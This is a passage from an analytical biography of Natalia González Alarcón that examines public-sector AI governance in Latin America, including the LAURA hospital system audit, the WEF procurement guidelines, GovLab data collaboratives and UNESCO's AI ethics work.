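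The main example is LAURA, a Brazilian system that warns hospital staff when a patient may be getting worse. In 2021, fAIr LAC and the consultancy Eticas audited it with the developers' agreement. Users found it easy to use, and its privacy policy was thorough. But the developers had not explained the model's limits well enough, and its predictions were less accurate for younger women, even though they were well represented in the data. Eticas' final report, *Robô Laura*, breaks down the false negatives (patients who deteriorated without a warning) by age and sex.

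The post concludes that audits should be required for systems that directly affect people's well-being. This goes further than the manual, which is optional for officials.

### Does voluntary guidance change practice?

The LAURA audit is the best evidence that it can. The developers volunteered, and the auditors found a fault that an overall accuracy figure could have hidden. The post reports that the results informed the developers about improvements, but not whether they made them. Developers who volunteer for an audit are probably more careful than those who refuse, so the systems that most need an audit may never get one.

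The evidence that the manual itself works is weaker. The IDB's package includes testimonial videos, which can show that some people found the tools helpful but not how many projects changed. The bank's report on the eye clinics in Jalisco, *Implementación de inteligencia artificial para mejorar la atención de la retinopatía diabética*, has a section on the project's feasibility. But the clinics opened in August 2021, a month before the bank issued the manual, so the published version cannot have shaped the launch, though the team may have seen a draft. To show that the manual works, someone would have to count the ministries that used it and find out which projects they changed or abandoned as a result.

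Microsoft's research project *AI Fairness Checklist* notes that checklists have saved lives in aviation and medicine, but warns that people may misuse or ignore them unless the checklists meet the needs of those doing the work. The IDB's worksheet has some advantages here because it deals with ordinary matters such as budgets, staff and records. Its questions also overlap with those in a guide to public-sector AI from CEPAL, the UN's economic commission for the region. Both cover understanding the problem and mapping the data.

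Dixon (2024), in a World Privacy Forum report, urged governments and multilateral institutions to address conflicts of interest and make sure that AI governance tools serve their policy goals. This criticism applies to self-assessment, though it is not specific to Latin America. The official who fills in the worksheet may also want the project to go ahead, and nothing in the worksheet requires an outsider to review the answers.

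The certification promised in the 2020 plan would add an outside check, but the later IDB Lab programme offers certification to companies rather than ministries. Governments did get consulting under fAIr LAC+, according to the Jamaica Observer, and advisers can challenge a weak answer, which a form can't do.

The bank also lends money, so it could go further and refuse to finance a public AI project until an independent reviewer had approved the worksheet and the monitoring plan. Governments could write similar requirements into their contracts when they buy AI.

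## What has she done outside the IDB and since leaving it?

González Alarcón's IDB biography lists a World Economic Forum fellowship on how governments buy AI. The Forum is a Geneva-based organisation that brings governments and companies together. After the IDB, she did research at The GovLab and then went to UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture.

### Public procurement of AI

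The fellowship's dates are unknown. The World Economic Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box* says on its overview page that the Forum began its project on AI in government in November 2018. If she worked on that project, she joined it after her summer at New America, and her time at the Forum may have overlapped with her early work at the IDB.

Her contribution is also unclear, and there is no basis for crediting her with any particular guideline. The project's guidelines, the World Economic Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box* (2020), describe project fellows from the UK government's Office for AI, Deloitte and Salesforce, but her biographies mention none of these organisations. The Forum's later paper, *Unpacking AI Procurement in a Box* (2022), does not name her on its contributors page, though that page links to a longer list.

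The Forum released the toolkit in June 2020. Under its guidelines, government buyers should start with a need rather than a product, consider relevant laws and codes of practice, and talk to possible suppliers. They should also check whether the data are accessible and whether they are biased, assemble a team with varied expertise, and make sure the system is transparent and someone is accountable for it.

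The 2022 paper adds that a buyer should know whether the supplier will train staff after delivery, who will monitor the model and how often someone will audit it. The contract should also cover "concept drift", the loss of accuracy over time, which was a risk identified in the IDB's 2020 plan. Without such a clause, an agency might have to pay again to repair the system.

Two public bodies in São Paulo tried the guidelines in 2021. The metro, which carries more than five million passengers a day, wanted to use cameras and sensors to detect when its tracks needed maintenance. It chose a form of contract that pays for developing and testing a prototype, because this didn't require a finished product. It also set up an independent board of specialists, since a supplier usually knows far more about the technology than the buyer. The other pilot was at the Hospital das Clínicas, which had more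 than 60 separate IT systems. The hospital spent most of its effort connecting them and reorganising departments before it could make much use of AI.

The pilots suggest that the guidelines are practical, but they give no evidence that the guidelines lead to better or fairer systems. Some of the measures the World Economic Forum proposed for future pilots count activity, such as training sessions and media coverage, so an agency could do well on them and still buy a poor system.

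Procurement rules also don't cover the AI that governments build themselves. Of 44 tools the group Transparência Brasil found in the Brazilian public sector, at least 33 were built in-house. The Forum's paper recommends the same oversight for bought and in-house tools. That seems right, since a person who loses a benefit because of a faulty model has the same complaint whoever wrote the software.

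### Data collaboratives at The GovLab

At The GovLab, González Alarcón worked on data and AI governance. In November 2023 she and Stefaan Verhulst, the centre's co-founder, published an article about data collaboratives, in which organisations from different sectors share data for a public purpose. The article explains a guide that The GovLab had developed with the IDB and launched on 11 October, so she was still working on a project involving her former employer. The article does not identify who wrote the guide, and her part in writing it is unknown.

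In *Unlocking Data Flows Through Data Collaboratives* (2023), González Alarcón and Verhulst began with the growth in data from phones, shops and transport. A company collects such data for its own purposes, but a city might use them to plan a bus route or a clinic. There is a risk that someone will misuse the data, and a risk that nobody will use them when they could have helped. González Alarcón and Verhulst saw data collaboratives as a way to manage both risks, because the partners can agree on who gets access and for what. Sometimes the holder can keep the data and share only the results of an analysis.

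The guide has seven recommendations for governments. They should agree on the values behind the work, write suitable laws, train people to manage shared data, and invest in infrastructure and standards. They should also encourage officials to use data, build lasting procedures rather than one-off solutions, and obtain social licence. For the people who set up a collaborative, there are five steps:

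1. Define the problem.
2. Work out which data would help and who has them.
3. Establish what each side would gain from sharing.
4. Match the need with the available data.
5. Plan how to measure the effect.

Bogotá provides the clearest example. The city had created "Care Blocks", areas where people who look after relatives can study, exercise or get legal advice while others provide the care. Diana Rodríguez, the city's women's secretary, wanted to know how people reached these services and whether access could be easier. Her team defined its questions and the data it needed, held sessions with data users and other interested groups, and then began a pilot to collect data from people who used the services and people who didn't. Including the second group matters because a survey of people already at a Care Block can't show what keeps others away.

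In another example, Julia Dias of the IDB described a consortium of development organisations that gets free data from technology companies. All the organisations use the same agreement, so a company does not have to negotiate with each of them. But the arrangement depends on the companies' goodwill, so a government that builds a service around free data needs a plan in case the company stops providing it.

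Alberto Palomo, Spain's chief data officer, argued that laws and local initiative were both necessary. He said European laws could set common rules but would not create any projects. His point also applies to the guide, since a country could follow all seven recommendations and still have no collaborative that anyone uses.

The article's evidence comes mainly from people who ran or promoted these projects. It covers what they built and hoped to achieve, but includes little on whether services improved. Social licence is one of the article's recommendations for governments, yet none of its five steps includes asking people whether they accept the new use of their data. The worksheet in the 2021 manual does cover this, but only in a late section.

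She had probably left The GovLab by November 2024, when she was at UNESCO, and in 2025 the IDB described her work at The GovLab as a previous job. The GovLab's *Team* page still showed her name in September 2026, but with no title or description, which is not enough to establish that she still worked there.

### The UNESCO post

On its 2025 award page, the IDB calls her the "expert coordinator" of UNESCO's agenda on ethics and AI for Latin America. She helped governments and companies in the region apply UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Her biography in Prosic's *Memoria de las Jornadas de Investigación y Análisis IA* (2025), a conference volume from the University of Costa Rica, lists the same role. Neither source includes a start date.

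UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on 23 November 2021. It is not a treaty, so each country decides how to put it into practice. Its ten principles, which include proportionality, fairness, privacy, human oversight and accountability, overlap heavily with the OECD principles in the IDB's 2020 plan. It also covers eleven policy areas, including gender, the environment, culture and work, so it is broader than the IDB's guidance, which dealt mainly with particular systems in social services.

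UNESCO has two main tools for applying it. The Readiness Assessment Methodology examines how prepared a country is to develop and use AI responsibly. It might show, for example, that the country has no authority that can investigate complaints about AI. The Ethical Impact Assessment is meant to bring the principles into the design and use of individual systems. It might show that a hospital's system needs better data.

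In her November 2024 slides, González Alarcón reported that 58 countries were moving ahead with the readiness assessment, but that only 6 had finished it. Another 4 were preparing to present their results, 13 had a first draft, 11 were collecting data and holding consultations, and 24 were about to begin. By September 2025, more than 60 countries were carrying it out, including over 15 in Latin America and the Caribbean, according to her chapter in the Costa Rican volume.

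The programme also included regional meetings of ministers and senior officials, held in Santiago in October 2023 and in Montevideo a year later. In Montevideo they signed a declaration with a plan to work together on regulation, skills and jobs, gender and diversity, the environment, and infrastructure. Working together could help smaller countries that cannot afford to develop all their own tools. González Alarcón presented the meetings as a regional success, though the declaration is only a commitment to act.

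UNESCO also had a business council, co-chaired by Microsoft and Telefónica, which had both been partners in fAIr LAC. The council was working on the design and use of the Ethical Impact Assessment. The companies' technical knowledge could benefit the assessment, but their involvement creates the same conflict of interest as in fAIr LAC, because they sell AI.

There is little evidence of González Alarcón's individual work in the post. González Zepeda and Martínez Pinto list her among ten people, five of them from UNESCO, who gave technical comments on a document on the UN's Mexican website. No source connects her with a particular country's readiness assessment or with the wording of the Montevideo declaration.

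### AI as a social conversation

She gave her fullest public account of her own views in a November 2024 talk at the University of Costa Rica, titled, in translation, "Artificial intelligence, a social conversation, not a technical one". She argued that decisions about AI should involve all of society, because AI's benefits and drawbacks depend on existing inequalities.

She began with internet access. According to the 2024 slides, 35% of people in Latin America and the Caribbean had none, and fewer than 60% of Latin American households had the fixed connections needed for video calls. Even a telemedicine system that worked perfectly could leave these people out. The slides also included a forecast that energy demand from AI would match Belgium's annual electricity use by 2026, with the environmental damage falling hardest on vulnerable people.

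One of her figures has a different meaning in the written version. According to the slides, women and girls were 25% less likely to know how to use digital technology for basic purposes. In the 2025 chapter, the 25% refers to activities that create value, such as finding work, while the chapter says women use the internet for more basic tasks. Neither version gives a source, so the figure needs checking before anyone repeats it.

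González Alarcón also listed four narratives that she thought people should resist:

- The possible effects of AI will only become visible some years from now.
- AI is too complex for the average person, so technical people should deal with it.
- Talking about regulation means opposing innovation and economic development.
- Users, rather than platforms and developers, are to blame for the harm technology does.

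The slides state these briefly and do not answer each one. The claim that the effects lie in the future is the easiest to reject. For example, the 2021 audit of LAURA, a hospital warning system, had already found that it was less accurate for younger women.

Her objection to leaving AI to technical people is also strong, because people cannot decide which errors are acceptable by measurement alone, just as they cannot choose between definitions of fairness that way. Technical skill is still essential, because people need the measurements to know that there is a choice to make.

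The narrative about regulation is harder to dismiss completely. Regulation can help innovation, for instance by making hospitals confident enough to buy a new system, but particular laws can also hinder it. In the same volume, the lawyer Daniel Rodríguez Maffioli argued that the European Union's AI Act could discourage research and hurt small companies. He also thought that Latin American countries were copying it without considering whether their regulators had the staff and money to enforce such rules. He did not oppose regulation in general, and recommended flexible rules based on risk.

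Rodríguez Maffioli and González Alarcón disagree more directly on whether the need for AI regulation is settled. In her chapter in Prosic's volume, she wrote that people no longer ask whether AI needs regulation, only how to govern it effectively. In the next chapter, he asks whether AI should be regulated at all and complains that people have answered too quickly. Her statement describes the direction of policy in many countries, but it overstates how much people agree.

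On blame, she was right that ordinary users have little control. A patient cannot inspect the software that decides their place in a queue. But "users" can also mean hospitals or ministries, which have duties of their own. If a developer warns that a model is unreliable for children and a hospital uses it on them anyway, the hospital bears much of the responsibility.

#### Principles, processes and policies

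González Alarcón then divided the instruments for governing AI into three kinds:

| Instrument | Her description | Her examples |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Flexible ideals that guide action | The UNESCO Recommendation, Colombia's ethical framework, declarations |
| Processes | Methods or guides for applying principles or policies | Registers of algorithms, guides to obtaining social licence |
| Policies | Clear directions or rules that people can act on | National AI strategies, standards for algorithmic transparency, guides to buying AI |

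Transparency, for example, is the principle that people should know when an algorithm affects them. If there is only the principle, a ministry can agree with it and publish nothing. A public register is a process that gives people somewhere to look, and a policy could require every ministry to enter its systems in the register by a certain date.

The division is useful for showing what is missing, but the distinction between processes and policies is unclear. A procurement guide may be optional, and a national strategy can be full of general aims, yet she put both under policies. It might be more useful to classify each instrument by who has to follow it and what happens if they don't. Peru's AI law would then be classified differently from most of her examples. In November 2024 she described it as the only such law in the region, and Peru was still writing the rules for applying it.

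Much of the rest of the talk was standard UNESCO material: the Recommendation, its tools, the regional meetings, the business council, a network of women working on AI ethics, and a global observatory. The title, the narratives and the three kinds of instrument seem closer to her own argument, although the slides do not separate her views from UNESCO's. The published chapter keeps the social argument but omits the four narratives and the three-part division of instruments, so the slides are the source for both.

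### 2025 and 2026

Her UNESCO biography appears on the IDB's award page for Gobernarte 2025. The page lists six projects, including a system to predict urban maintenance needs in São Paulo and a digital identity scheme in the Argentine municipality of Escobar. It also profiles González Alarcón and six other specialists, without explaining their part in the award. Their expertise is mostly in AI and innovation or in digital identity, which matches the projects, so they may have been judges. That is only an inference, and the page gives no basis for describing her as a winner.

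Her role in 2026 is unclear. In July, SciDev.Net's *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026) identified Gisselle Burbano as head of AI ethics for Latin America at UNESCO's office in Montevideo. The title is close to the one González Alarcón had held, but the article does not mention her, so Burbano may have replaced her or held a different post.

The work continued in June 2026, when more than 20 countries met in the Dominican Republic and agreed on a plan for 2026 and 2027 that included a group of specialists on disinformation. Burbano said the most important measure of success was how many countries turned their commitments into public policies. This is a better test than counting declarations or assessments, and it addresses the gap between principles and practice that González Alarcón had described.

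She may also have contributed to a 2026 plan for companies. Díaz Parra (2026), in *Roadmap for AI Governance in Latin America’s Private Sector*, credits a Natalia González Alarcón with "research compilation and support". A Colombian technology industry chamber produced the plan with the Center for International Private Enterprise (CIPE), an American organisation that promotes markets and democracy. According to CIPE, they presented it in Bogotá on 9 April 2026. The full name, the subject and the Colombian connection all fit, but the credit includes no biography or employer. It could be someone else with the same name, so the plan does not belong on a list of her work without confirmation.
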